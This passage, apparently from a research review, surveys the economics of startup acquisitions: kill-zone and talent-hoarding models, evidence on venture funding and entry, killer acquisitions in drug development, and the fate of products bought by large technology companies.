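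The result changes if companies choose only how much to spend, not which approach to take. Letina and colleagues give an example in which the chance of innovation under a ban is 11.75%. If the law allows acquisitions, the chance is about 14.6% when the startup captures the whole gain from merging and 11.62% when the incumbent does, so the ban slightly increases innovation in the second case. The model with many approaches fits research into a new kind of AI system, where nobody knows which method will work, better than it fits a product that any competent team could build with enough money.

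They also consider policies milder than a ban. A tax on acquisitions would probably reduce innovation, as a ban does. Making IPOs more profitable, for instance by taxing them less, would increase innovation, because startups that don't sell to an incumbent would earn more.

### Copying and the kill zone

An incumbent can also copy a startup's product instead of buying the company. Shelegia and Motta (2021), in *The "kill zone"*, model a startup that sells an add-on for an incumbent's main product, such as an app for its platform. The startup then plans either a substitute for the main product or a second add-on. The incumbent sees the startup's choice and decides whether to copy the existing add-on.

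Suppose the main product is worth 20 to users and each add-on is worth 10. The two companies share the value of each add-on equally. The startup's substitute would be worth 31 to users. Developing either new product costs the startup 4. The table shows total profits over two periods, one before the new product and one after.

| Startup's plan | Incumbent's response | Startup's profit | Incumbent's profit before copying costs |
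|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Leaves the add-on alone | 22 | 25 |
| Substitute | Copies the add-on | 0 | 60 |
| Second add-on | Leaves the first add-on alone | 11 | 55 |
| Second add-on | Copies the first add-on | 0 | 60 |

If copying costs 10, the incumbent copies a startup that plans a substitute, because 50 is more than 25. It doesn't copy a startup that plans a second add-on, because 50 is less than 55 and the new add-on will make the incumbent's product more valuable. The startup expects this, so it stays out of the market for substitutes (the kill zone) and develops the second add-on, although an uncopied substitute would have earned it twice as much.

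Copying works here because the startup needs outside money. After its first add-on is copied, the startup could still earn 11 from the substitute. Investors want the founders to keep enough of that to motivate them to work hard, which in this example is 10. That leaves only 1 to repay an investment of 4, so nobody funds the substitute, even though it would have been profitable.

If the startup had 3 of its own, it could raise the rest and go ahead. A company that has just raised a very large round is therefore hard to stop in this way. The incumbent must also be able to tell what the startup is planning, or it could not treat the two plans differently. In the published version, *The "Kill Zone"* (Motta and Shelegia, 2025), copying instead lowers the startup's profit from the new platform, which weakens its incentive to invest. A kill zone can therefore arise even without a shortage of funding.

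The move to a second add-on can be good or bad for society. In the example, the substitute would add 11 in value and the add-on 10, so society loses a little. If the substitute were only slightly better than the incumbent's product, society would gain more from the add-on.

When Shelegia and Motta allow acquisitions in their model, the kill zone shrinks but doesn't disappear. The startup has a new reason to develop a substitute, because the incumbent might buy the startup to avoid competing with it. But the incumbent can also copy the add-on to lower the acquisition price. Shelegia and Motta cite a congressional report on Houseparty, a video chat app whose founders turned down an approach from Facebook. Shortly afterwards, Facebook announced a similar service, and Houseparty lost half its active users between 2017 and 2018. This is consistent with the model, although users may have left for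 other reasons.

Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026) view acquisitions less favorably in *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*. In their model, an incumbent that buys one startup can discourage others from entering and change what they work on. Facing less competition, the incumbent may then shelve the technology it bought. The startup it buys, meanwhile, has an even stronger reason to enter in the hope of a buyout. These results differ from Shelegia and Motta's largely because their model has only one startup, so a purchase can't discourage others. Teh and colleagues conclude that blocking some acquisitions may be best for consumers, but not that authorities should ban them all, because some combine technologies usefully.

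Customers can create a kill zone too. Shelegia and Motta describe a model in which a new platform needs expert users to make the effort to adopt it early. If those users expect the incumbent to buy the platform, they don't switch, and investors see no reason to fund it. The model assumes that early users determine whether the platform succeeds, so it fits a social network better than a tool that is as useful to its first customer as to later ones.

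### Making something the buyer can use

The hospital software was an example of a product that complements the buyer's business. It was worth 40 to the startup and 70 to an incumbent that already had hospitals as customers, so it sold for 55 even though it posed no competitive threat to anyone.

The price depends heavily on what the startup could do without that buyer. If the software worked only inside the incumbent's own system, the startup would earn nothing alone. Its half of the 70 gained from merging would be 35, less than the 45 it could get for the threatening assistant. If a second incumbent could earn 60 from the software, the first would have to offer at least 60 to buy the startup. A founder who plans to sell therefore has good reason to make a product that works with several companies' systems, even if a closer fit with one of them would be technically better.

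Dijk and colleagues describe a model by Bryan and Hovenkamp in which a startup can't make products itself and must transfer its technology to either a dominant company or a less efficient competitor. When the startup expects a sale, it directs its research towards the dominant company's needs. Even if the dominant company buys the technology and uses it fully, it may become harder to compete with because its lead over the weaker company grows.

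Models differ on whether the prospect of a sale leads startups to build complements or substitutes. Dijk and colleagues cite work by Warg in which acquisitions make complements more likely, whereas Shelegia and Motta find that they favor substitutes. In Shelegia and Motta's model, the incumbent already receives half the value of every complement without owning the startup. Merging would not increase the two companies' combined profits, so there is no gain for the startup to share. A complement sells for a high price only if the buyer can do something with it that the two companies could not do through an ordinary contract.

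### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) ask whether buying a startup mainly for its staff, known as an acquihire, is harmless when the startup doesn't compete with the buyer. Their model has two rival companies and a startup in an unrelated market. The startup's team may be a strong or weak match for each company, and each company knows only the quality of its own match. One company finds the startup first and can make an offer before the other.

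Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 and a startup earns 10. A buyer that is a strong match for the startup would earn 130, and its rival's profit would fall to 70. A buyer that is a weak match would earn only 106. The startup costs 10 to buy, so the weakly matched buyer would lose 4, and the team would have been more productive if the startup had stayed independent.

The first company may buy it anyway. If it doesn't, the second company might turn out to be a strong match, and the first would lose 30. With λ as the probability of a strong match, the purchase pays if

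λ × 30 ≥ 4

or whenever λ is above about 13%. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, because the company employs people who would be more useful elsewhere in order to keep them from a rival.

The argument depends on the difference between people and technology. A company that buys technology it can't use well can license it to a rival that can, and both will profit. It can't sell its employees, because it doesn't own them. When Benkert and colleagues model a startup that has valuable technology as well as a good team, the companies still hoard the team but have no reason to hoard the technology.

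Hoarding also depends on one company finding the startup before the other. If both bid at once, a company with a strong match will often outbid one with a weak match. A team led by a famous AI researcher is therefore less likely to be hoarded than an obscure team. But small purchases are common. Benkert and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission study of purchases that fell outside the merger notification rules, made by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019. About 65% of the purchases cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved startups with fewer than ten employees.

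Hoarding is most likely in markets with a few companies, especially when a dominant company faces a challenger, and it can be more common with three companies than with two. A monopoly with no likely challenger has nobody to keep the team from, and in a market with many companies, one rival's improvement does little damage to any of the others.

Customers lose the startup's product when the team leaves, as happened with the file-sharing service Drop.io, which Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly closed, but they may gain if the buyer's own products improve. Suppose the startup's product is worth 8 to its users, a strong match makes the buyer's products worth 20 more to customers, and a weak match makes them worth 2 more. If λ is below 13%, companies don't hoard, so every purchase is a strong match and customers gain. If λ is between 13% and a third, companies hoard and customers lose on average.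 Above a third, companies still hoard, but enough purchases are strong matches for customers to gain on average. An authority that can't tell strong matches from weak ones would find it hard to write a sensible rule.

Hoarding can also make jobs less secure. Benkert and colleagues add a second period to their model, in which a recession may make teams less useful to their new employers. Companies that hoard talent hire more people before a recession and may lay off more of them when it comes, because a company has less reason to keep a team once rivals no longer want it.

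In the basic model, founders have no reason to assemble a team for sale, because the buyer has all the bargaining power and pays 10, which is what the startup would have earned by staying independent. If the founders can claim half the gain from a strong match, they get a better price, but hoarding is then profitable only if λ is above 20% instead of 13%. Founders could also raise the price by making sure that several companies know about the team, but that would make a company with little use for the team less likely to buy the startup just to keep it from a rival.

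## Studies of whether the prospect of a sale changes what is founded and funded

In theory, the prospect of a sale can attract founders to a market or keep them away. Economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger by comparing markets, regions and industries where startups had better or worse prospects of being sold. Nearly all their data predate the current AI boom.

### Enterprise software

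*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2024) studies enterprise software, such as the accounting and file-sharing programs that businesses use. More than 90% of the industry's successful venture-backed startups are acquired instead of going public. Eisfeld collected product descriptions from Capterra, a search site for business software, and used text analysis to group similar products into markets. The main estimates cover 440 markets from 2014 to 2019. The study counts a startup as entering a market when it first raises venture capital, so it measures founding and funding together.

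Besides attracting founders who hope to sell, acquisitions can deter others, because a strong buyer may make the startup it bought a tougher competitor.

Eisfeld uses a different comparison for each effect. A sale to any buyer can make a startup's owners rich, so the prospect of a sale should draw more startups into markets where they are often acquired than into equally profitable markets where they rarely are. Only a buyer with its own enterprise software is likely to make the startup a tougher competitor, so Eisfeld estimates that effect from entry around the time of large acquisitions by such buyers.

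Suppose two markets are equally profitable. In the first, 12% of startups are sold each year and four new ones enter. In the second, 4% are sold and two enter, so each additional four percentage points in the chance of a sale brings one more entrant. Then a large software company buys a leading startup in the first market, and entry there falls from four to three. Blocking only that purchase would keep entry at four, but blocking every sale would reduce it to one, because the prospect of a sale attracts the other three entrants.

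The full model puts a value on having entered a market:

V = a × p × $130 million + b × q × $768 million + (1 − p − q) × (profit + 0.9 × V next quarter)

Here p is the chance that the startup sells in a given quarter and q is the chance that it goes public. The dollar figures are the median sale price and the median value at listing. Profit depends on the number of competitors and on how many of those have been bought by strong software companies. Eisfeld can't observe profits and instead estimates them, along with the weights a and b, from the markets that startups chose to enter.

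Startups enter more often where they are more likely to be acquired, as the estimated weight on a future sale is clearly positive. The evidence that acquisitions deter other startups is weaker. The effect is marginally significant for purchases by the five largest technology companies and by newer companies such as Salesforce, but not significant for enterprise software buyers as a whole.

Eisfeld then simulated what would have happened to entry if the authorities had blocked acquisitions from 2014.

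| Acquisitions blocked | What happens to startups that can't sell | Change in entry in the average market |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases by the biggest and newer technology companies | They can still sell to others | +0.4% |
| All | They can earn profits forever | +5.1% |
| All | Extra 0.25% chance each quarter that profits end | −4.2% |
| All | Extra 0.5% chance each quarter that profits end | −10.7% |

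The result of a complete ban depends on extra startup failure rates that Eisfeld assumes rather than estimates. Eisfeld considers it unrealistic that startups would compete forever, because investors might stop funding companies they could never sell. In markets where competing earns little compared with selling, simulated entry falls by 8% to 20%.

A later version of the paper, Eisfeld (2025), estimates that entry would fall by about 16% in the average market if the authorities blocked all startup acquisitions. Blocking only incumbents' high-priced purchases would slightly raise entry. Both versions suggest that a complete ban would be worse for entry than a narrow one.

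The main weakness is that a new technology may attract founders and buyers at the same time. Eisfeld sorts markets into twenty groups by profitability, which removes only part of this problem. In the model, each potential startup has a single market, which it either enters or stays out of for good, so we can't tell whether founders discouraged by a ban would have given up or built something else.

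Of the 2,973 startup acquisitions between 2012 and 2020 in Eisfeld's records, only about 5% were by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft, while 21% were by other startups. The acquired startup's product competed with one of the buyer's in the same narrow market in only 8% of acquisitions. Founders who planned to sell therefore had more reason to make something a buyer could use than to threaten its main product. The 8% may be too low, though, because Eisfeld couldn't see products that buyers were still developing.

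### Two changes in antitrust enforcement

Changes in enforcement offer another test, because founders and investors don't control them. In 2013 the US Department of Justice closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Zhang, 2024) uses data on 10,444 venture-backed startups from 2008 to 2017 to compare those the closures left farther from an office with those whose nearest office stayed open.

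Venture investment in the affected startups fell by 17% relative to the others. In the states that the closed offices had covered, the number of startups raising their first venture money fell by 11.8% relative to other states. Zhang compared patent applications using different delays, to allow time for research to lead to an application. Affected startups applied for 12.5% to 17.2% fewer patents at every delay except two years, where the drop was about 11% and not statistically significant.

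Funding fell by 22.1% in industries dominated by a few companies and showed no clear change in more competitive ones. This fits Zhang's explanation that investors feared incumbents would use unfair tactics against startups once fewer officials were watching.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness. The remaining offices were in Chicago, New York and San Francisco, so the comparison group includes the country's main centers of venture capital. If investors moved money towards those cities after 2013 for other reasons, startups elsewhere would seem to have suffered from the closures. Zhang found that the two groups had followed similar paths before 2013 and that their states' economies grew at similar rates afterwards, but neither check rules out such a shift.

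In China, stricter enforcement was also followed by less investment. In February 2021 the government introduced guidelines on exclusive contracts, discriminatory pricing, and aggressive acquisitions and investments by large online platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, compared 41 industries in which the platforms had been active with 127 others between 2020 and 2022. Investments fell by 22.66% in the affected industries relative to the others, mostly in early funding rounds, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37%.

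The published paper, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, concludes that the guidelines did not increase entrepreneurship in these markets. Rong and colleagues attribute this to founders' and investors' uncertainty about which business models the authorities would allow. But China also took other measures against internet companies in 2021, including restrictions on private tutoring, which may have affected some of the same industries. The data also end less than two years after the guidelines took effect.

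The two results can both be right because the policies changed different things. The American field offices mainly pursued cartels and unfair business practices, and handled mergers only when they had staff to spare. After the offices closed, a startup's chance of going public fell by 1.5 percentage points, but its chance of being acquired did not change significantly. The Chinese guidelines gave startups more protection, but they also restricted the platforms that might have bought or funded them.

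Suppose protection from unfair tactics adds $10 million to a startup's value, and the chance of selling to a platform adds $15 million. If the government withdraws the protection, the startup's value falls by $10 million. If it introduces the protection but rules out the sale, the value falls by $5 million overall. Investors have reason to pull back in both cases.

Timing may also matter, because a sudden change in the rules can frighten investors at first, even if startups benefit once people understand what is allowed. The largest fall in patents that Zhang found came after four years, longer than Rong and colleagues could follow the Chinese industries. Neither study isolates the effect of merger enforcement, so both are weaker evidence than Eisfeld's about the effect of a possible sale.

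### Funding after large technology companies buy startups

In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) examined what happened to startups similar to companies that Google or Facebook bought in large deals. They identified nine software acquisitions worth more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018, including WhatsApp, a messaging service, and Waze, a navigation app. For each deal, they used PitchBook's similarity scores to select the similar startups, then measured those startups' share of early venture investment in software.

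Kamepalli and colleagues studied venture funding after Google and Facebook bought software companies for more than $500 million. In the three years after a purchase, the share of software venture investment going to startups similar to the acquired company fell by more than 40%, and their share of deals fell by more than 20%. After 178 other software acquisitions above the same price, the share of investment rose by more than 40%. The researchers attribute the fall after Google and Facebook purchases to early users who won't switch to a new platform they expect the incumbent to buy.

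Entry for buyout, or founding a startup in order to sell it, could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten startups build mapping apps in the hope of selling to Google. Once Google buys one, the other nine have lost their most likely buyer, and their investors may stop funding them. Kamepalli and colleagues therefore repeated the test on startups that were only moderately similar to the acquired company, and funding still fell sharply. This makes entry for buyout a less likely explanation, although some of those founders may have hoped for the same buyer.

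A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less money. If similar startups' share of software investment falls from 2% to 1.2% while total investment doubles, they raise 20% more. Large companies may also buy when a field is at its most fashionable. The number of social media deals peaked in 2014, the year Facebook bought WhatsApp, and might have fallen afterward even without that purchase. The study covers only nine purchases, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

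Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups*, studied 742 product markets in the United States and Europe from 2003 to 2021 and found that entry and venture funding fell after large American technology companies bought startups in a market. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, studied several hundred purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft and also found a clear fall in venture investment. The effect on patents varied with the buyer and the period. The effects on both investment and patents became more favourable as the five companies' products became more alike, which the researchers attribute to stronger competition between them.

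By contrast, Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found that acquisitions increased venture investment in the acquired startups' business areas, especially areas with few startups and a lot of past or expected acquisition activity. They compared investment in the business areas of American startups acquired between 2014 and 2016 with investment in the areas of similar startups that stayed independent. Purchases by the largest technology companies had an effect similar to that of purchases by other large buyers. Jin and colleagues think investors see a purchase as a sign that a business area is promising.

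Their comparison group helps account for fashion, because a fashionable field will contain both startups that sold and startups that didn't. But buyers may be good at spotting areas about to grow, in which case investment would have risen without the purchase. *Effects of Big Tech Acquisitions on Start-up Funding and Innovation* (2021) also reports a positive, though temporary, effect, based on more than 32,000 venture deals and nearly 400 purchases by the same five companies between 2010 and 2020.

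The studies may disagree partly because they cover purchases of different sizes. Kamepalli and colleagues studied only very expensive ones, which are the most likely to strengthen a dominant platform, while the larger samples include many small deals that may do little besides attract attention to a field. Size can't be the only reason, though, because Gugler and colleagues examined the same five buyers as the 2021 study and reached the opposite conclusion about funding. Their choice of markets and comparison groups must matter too. The evidence is too mixed to say that funding usually falls when a large technology company buys a startup, though it may fall after the biggest platform purchases.

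### The effect on economic growth

If there were fewer startups, incumbents might do more research of their own, so innovation would not necessarily fall. In *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, Fons-Rosen, Roldan-Blanco and Schmitz (2024) used a model of the American economy to estimate the net effect. In their model, a ban on startup acquisitions affects growth by changing the number of startups, the amount of research incumbents do, and the share of startup ideas that become products.

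The researchers set the model's values using data from 2000 to 2020 on acquisitions of startups less than six years old. They compared patents owned by acquired startups with similar patents owned by other companies, and treated later citations as a sign that someone was using the idea. The average acquisition had almost no effect on citations, but citations fell when the buyer and the startup were in the same industry.

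If a ban affected only the use of existing ideas, it would raise growth slightly, because large companies tend to make the purchases that lead to ideas being dropped. But in the full model, a ban also leads to 16.8% fewer startups. Incumbents do a little more research because startups are less likely to displace them, but not enough to make up the difference. Annual growth falls from 2% to 1.97%, which leaves the economy about 0.7% smaller after 25 years than it would be without the ban.

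Whether this small effect is positive or negative depends on how much buyers pay. The researchers assume that a startup sells for 49% more than it is worth on its own, so one worth $100 million would sell for $149 million. If the premium is above 90%, a ban raises growth. At premiums that high, acquisitions are less valuable to incumbents and startups that threaten them cost more to buy, so a ban raises incumbents' value more and gives them a stronger reason to do research.

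The conclusion has also changed between versions of the paper.

| Version | Policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ban on startup acquisitions | Growth rises by 0.03 percentage points a year and welfare by 1.8% |
| 2024 | Ban on startup acquisitions | Growth falls by 0.03 percentage points a year |
| 2026 | Tax that more than halves the number of acquisitions | Welfare rises by 0.48% |

In the newest version of their paper, Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) find that the best policy is a high tax on startup acquisitions, with a gain equivalent to a 0.48% increase in consumption. Banning only killer acquisitions brings almost no benefit once the model includes the effects on founders and incumbents. In the 2022 version, acquisitions also increased the number of startups and reduced incumbents' research, but that version gave more weight to the harm.

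All three versions find that restricting acquisitions would reduce the number of startups, but they differ on whether the economy would suffer. *Merger Policy for Platforms*, a separate model, finds that limits on acquisitions could restrain the largest platforms but that a blanket ban could slow innovation and growth, according to LSE's *New research suggests blanket bans on Big Tech acquisitions could reduce innovation* (2026).

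Fons-Rosen and colleagues also assume that each startup's idea applies to a randomly chosen product. Founders in the model decide whether to start a company, but they can't pick a product to make the company easier to sell. The model therefore leaves out any gain or loss from founders changing what they build.

### Startups with corporate investors

A corporate investor might steer a startup towards products that it or another incumbent would want to buy. *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), a study for the OECD, compares startups backed by corporate investors with startups backed by other venture investors. It covers 240 corporate investors from Europe and North America and more than 44,000 startups worldwide.

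After the first corporate investment, startups became less innovative for their size relative to the comparison group. The decline was larger when the investor came from a highly digital industry. Yet other inventors cited the corporate-backed startups' patents more often, and the startups were more likely to be acquired, usually by a company other than the corporate investor.

This is weak evidence that corporate investors prepare startups for a sale. It doesn't fit the simplest version of that idea, in which an investor shapes a startup in order to buy it. The investor's name and contacts might instead attract other buyers. Corporate investors also favored startups that already had many patents. Such startups may have been about to shift spending from research to sales anyway, which would reduce their innovation and make them more attractive to buyers.

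### How much of the gain founders keep

The prospect of a sale should matter less to founders if the buyer will take most of the gain. *Science, Startups, and the Problem of Value Capture* (Masclans, 2025) estimated how buyers and startups divided the value created when publicly traded American companies made 5,823 acquisitions between 1990 and 2022.

Masclans calculated a startup's gain from the sale price and the money investors had put in, and the buyer's gain from the unusual movement in its share price when it announced the deal. If shares in a company worth $10 billion rise 1% more than expected on the news, investors think the purchase is worth $100 million more to the company than it costs. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so Masclans used a statistical model to filter out some of that movement.

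Startups whose products relied on new scientific research kept 46 cents of each dollar of value created by their sale, while other startups kept 61 cents. Sales of science-based startups created about 20% more value, but not enough to make up for the smaller share. If the sale of an ordinary startup created $100 million in value, its owners would gain $61 million. The sale of a science-based startup would create $120 million, of which its owners would gain about $55 million.

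The gap was widest in energy and in manufacturing and materials, where science-based startups kept a 36% smaller share than other startups. Masclans attributes this to a shortage of buyers. Science-based startups in these sectors had up to 40% fewer potential buyers than other startups. For example, a startup with a new solar material may need a large manufacturer to produce it, and only a few companies have suitable factories. The gap was smallest in the life sciences, perhaps because strong patents and standard clinical trials make it easier to sell a drug early.

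This gives founders and investors a reason to prefer ideas that many companies could buy, even if another idea would be more valuable to society. But Masclans doesn't observe the ideas that founders and investors rejected. The sample contains only startups that sold to listed companies, so it leaves out failures, independent companies and sales to private buyers. The results are from a preliminary draft. Masclans used a language model to classify startups as science-based, and its labels agreed well with patent records where those existed.

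### Which products founders chose

Most of these studies count startups, funding rounds or patents. If a market goes from ten new startups a year to eight, the count doesn't show whether the two missing founders took jobs or started companies in another market. It also doesn't show whether the other eight startups changed their products to suit a buyer.

Studies of mobile apps come closer, because app stores record what each developer offers. *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) covers Google Play Store apps that competed with apps bought by the five largest technology companies between 2015 and 2019. After the purchases, developers tended to improve these apps less and move their effort to apps in other markets. Fewer new apps entered the affected markets, while prices showed no clear change. The purchases seem to have pushed developers away from the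 buyer's market, which fits a kill zone better than entry for buyout. But updating an app is much cheaper than founding a company, and many of these developers had no venture investors expecting an exit.

*The entry-deterring effects of synergies in complementor acquisitions* (published in 2024), by Rajagopalan, Yue, Wu and colleagues, examined which product categories more than 279,000 developers entered in Apple's App Store. Developers were less likely to enter a category when an acquisition there let the buyer combine products or technology usefully. This shows how developers respond to a stronger competitor, but not whether they choose categories where they might be acquired.

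Eisfeld cites research by Warg, which found that startups invest in technologies close to those of potential buyers. This is the most direct sign that startups choose their work with a sale in mind. Rong and colleagues found that new startups in the affected Chinese industries resembled the large platforms less after the 2021 guidelines. This finding fits two explanations. Founders may have avoided business models that could attract the authorities' attention, or they may have seen less point in resembling a platform that was no longer free to buy them.

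None of these studies has data on how AI startups choose their products. Eisfeld's simulations and the app store data on acquisitions from 2015 to 2019 both cover years before ChatGPT. Bena and colleagues classified what recent AI startups make, but did not relate those products to the startups' chances of being acquired. A direct test would need records of what AI founders were building before and after a likely buyer entered or left their market.

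## Studies of what happens to products and staff after a purchase

When founders build a product to sell their company, the buyer may not keep the product. In *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) traced 298 of the 327 companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. They found that about two-thirds of the 298 no longer had a product on offer by January 2025.

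### How many products survive

Bottan and Gautier sorted the companies into four groups. A continued product keeps its own name and website, as with Obsidian Entertainment, a game studio that Microsoft bought in 2018. An integrated product survives only as part of the buyer's range, as when Microsoft absorbed the video streaming tools of the startup Peer5 into its own software. Products in the third group, "not active", have disappeared along with the company's name and website. In the fourth group, the buyer announced it was closing the product.

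| Buyer | Continued | Integrated | Not active | Closure announced | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 14 | 11 | 39 | 9 | 9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 8 | 17 | 7 | 5 |
| Apple | 3 | 2 | 43 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 7 | 1 | 26 | 5 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 16 | 31 | 15 | 6 |
| All five | 61 | 38 | 156 | 43 | 29 |

Apple kept only five of the 55 acquired products whose fate is known, probably because it sells everything under one brand. Microsoft kept nearly half of its own, including many game studios whose names players already recognized.

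Other counts are similar. Gautier and Lamesch (2021) found that 60% of the products the same five companies bought between 2015 and 2017 had been discontinued. Smaller buyers close products too. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) cites Eisfeld's finding that 57% of all acquired software products were no longer offered under their original name. The figure was 80% when one of the five largest companies bought them.

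These figures overstate how much technology disappears. Gautier and Maitry, whose method Bottan and Gautier followed, also counted a product as inactive if the deal was an acquihire or the buyer had blended the product into a larger service without a recognizable name. Apple bought the voice AI startup Voysis in 2020 to improve its assistant Siri, so Voysis's work could reach iPhone users without the Voysis name.

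Almost 30% of the purchases that Gautier and Maitry studied were of companies in AI and data analysis, a category that includes speech recognition, image recognition and virtual assistants. The median age of these companies was four years. After adjusting for age, buyer and other differences, the researchers found no clear sign that AI products were more likely to disappear than others. But all the purchases came before the release of ChatGPT. A buyer can easily add a startup's speech recognition to its own assistant and drop the startup's brand, while a popular chatbot or coding tool may be worth keeping under its own name.

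### Drug projects that buyers stopped

A closure is most worrying when the buyer wants to avoid competition. The clearest evidence of this comes from the drug industry. Questcor sold the only drug of its type in the United States, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and never developed it. The Federal Trade Commission later argued that the purchase had removed an early threat to Questcor's monopoly.

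Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects. Drug databases record a project's progress whoever owns it, so the researchers could follow projects before and after a sale. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if the buyer had a drug or project that treated the same type of condition in the same way. For example, two blood pressure drugs would overlap only if they worked in the same way, such as by blocking calcium channels.

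Before the purchase, overlapping and non-overlapping projects progressed at similar rates. Afterwards, the chance of further development in a given year was 13.4% for overlapping projects and 17.5% for the others, after adjustment for other differences. To turn this gap into a number of killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases are a mixture of two kinds. In a fraction ν of them the buyer wants to stop the project, so it has no chance of continuing. The rest continue at the normal rate:

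13.4% = ν × 0 + (1 − ν) × 17.5%

An estimated 23.4% of the acquisitions of overlapping projects were killer acquisitions. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of those sold, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of all acquisitions, or 46 a year. The estimate rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year, if the normal rate of continued development is 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought.

Economists Incorporated, a consultancy, offers a more innocent explanation in *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. A company that already makes a similar drug may recognize a hopeless project sooner. If buyers with overlapping drugs and no wish to suppress anything would continue 15.5% of projects instead of 17.5%, the estimated share of killer acquisitions falls from 5.3% to about 3.1%. If they would continue only 13.4%, it falls to zero.

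Other findings by Cunningham and colleagues are hard to explain by buyers' expertise alone. Overlapping projects fared worse mainly when the buyer had few competitors and when the patent on its own drug was far from expiring. In both cases the buyer had more profit to protect, but there is no obvious reason for it to be better at judging drugs. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the price at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

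The researchers also tested other explanations. The result held even for startups with a single drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just keeping the best of a startup's projects. If buyers had wanted the technology, their later drugs should have resembled the acquired ones more closely, but they didn't. Buyers would also be expected to pay less for overlapping companies if those companies were already failing, but they didn't pay less.

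Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure whether the prospect of such a sale leads founders to develop close imitations of existing drugs, as some economic models predict.

### Why the method is hard to use on software

Software has no public record like the one for drug trials. A company can stop work on a program without telling anyone, or move the code into another product where outsiders can't recognize it. Overlap between the buyer's products and the startup's is also harder to define. The largest technology companies sell so many products that almost any startup's product resembles one of theirs, and a young startup may change its product several times. A software company may also be worth little without its engineers, whereas patents protect a drug even if its inventors leave.

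Gautier and Maitry tried a rough version of the test, treating a purchase as overlapping if the startup belonged to the buyer's highest-earning product category, such as advertising for Alphabet and Meta. Announced closures were more likely in these categories, but the difference was no longer clear when they counted every product that had disappeared. The first result is based on only 40 closures, and the categories are so broad that two products in the same one may not compete.

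Bottan and Gautier looked for closures that came soon after a purchase by a buyer that already had a similar product. Of the 36 announced closures they had enough information on, 21 came in the same calendar year as the purchase or the next one, and in nine of those the buyer had a similar product. Those nine are 3% of the 298 companies they traced, which is why they describe potentially problematic purchases as rare.

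The true number could be much higher, because this screen leaves out the 156 products that disappeared without an announcement. If a quarter of those were suspicious, the same proportion as among the 36 announced closures, the total would be 48 companies, or 16%. A buyer could also avoid suspicion by waiting before closing a product. Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped businesses manage their Apple devices, in 2020 and closed it two years later. Apple suggested several alternatives to customers, including its own Apple Business Essentials.

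A quick closure doesn't always indicate a killer acquisition, since Apple may have used Fleetsmith's technology to improve its own service. The 3% is therefore the share of cases that deserve a closer look, and the true share of killer acquisitions could be lower or higher. Bottan works for RBB Economics, a consultancy, but the article gives the counts and criteria, so readers can judge the screen for themselves.

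### Whether startups keep inventing

A startup may invent less after it is sold, even if the buyer has no wish to suppress its product. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025), an OECD study using data from 60 countries between 2001 and 2021, found that highly innovative startups applied for fewer patents after they were bought. The buyers' own innovation did not increase to make up for it. Buyers and startups often worked on similar technology in the same industry, so the researchers worry that some of these purchases served to limit competition.

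A fall in patents doesn't always mean a fall in innovation. A startup may file a lot of patents just before a sale to impress buyers, then return to its usual rate. Its engineers may also switch from inventing to getting the product ready for millions of users, or leave and file patents for someone else.

New patents may also appear under the buyer's name, where they are easy to miss. Suppose a startup that files five patents a year joins a company that files 2,000. If all five move to the buyer, the startup's count falls by 100% and the buyer's rises by 0.25%, far less than it might vary from year to year. A study of many purchases can detect smaller changes than a study of one, but there is still reason to be cautious about patent counts when a small company joins a very large one.

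*Slack Acquisitions*, an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that a buyer can absorb a startup's technology and never fully develop it, even without planning to shut it down. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (2024) is consistent with this. It used patent citations to measure how much the largest technology companies built on the inventions they had bought, and found only a temporary increase.

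Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) are more positive in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*. They studied 1,190 startup purchases by the same five companies and by Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm, which make chips and network equipment. Most of the startups had no patents, so patent studies miss most software purchases. Only 17% of the startups Facebook bought had any, compared with 70% of Qualcomm's.

Where startups did have patents, other inventors cited them more after the purchase. In an earlier draft, Ederer and colleagues estimated the increase at about 1.1 citations a year, compared with an average of 0.8 for patents in the sample. Some of the increase came from inventors outside the buying companies. This suggests that the purchases helped the technology spread, although buyers may simply be good at choosing inventions that are about to become important. By one way of dating the citations, the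 increase began before the sale.

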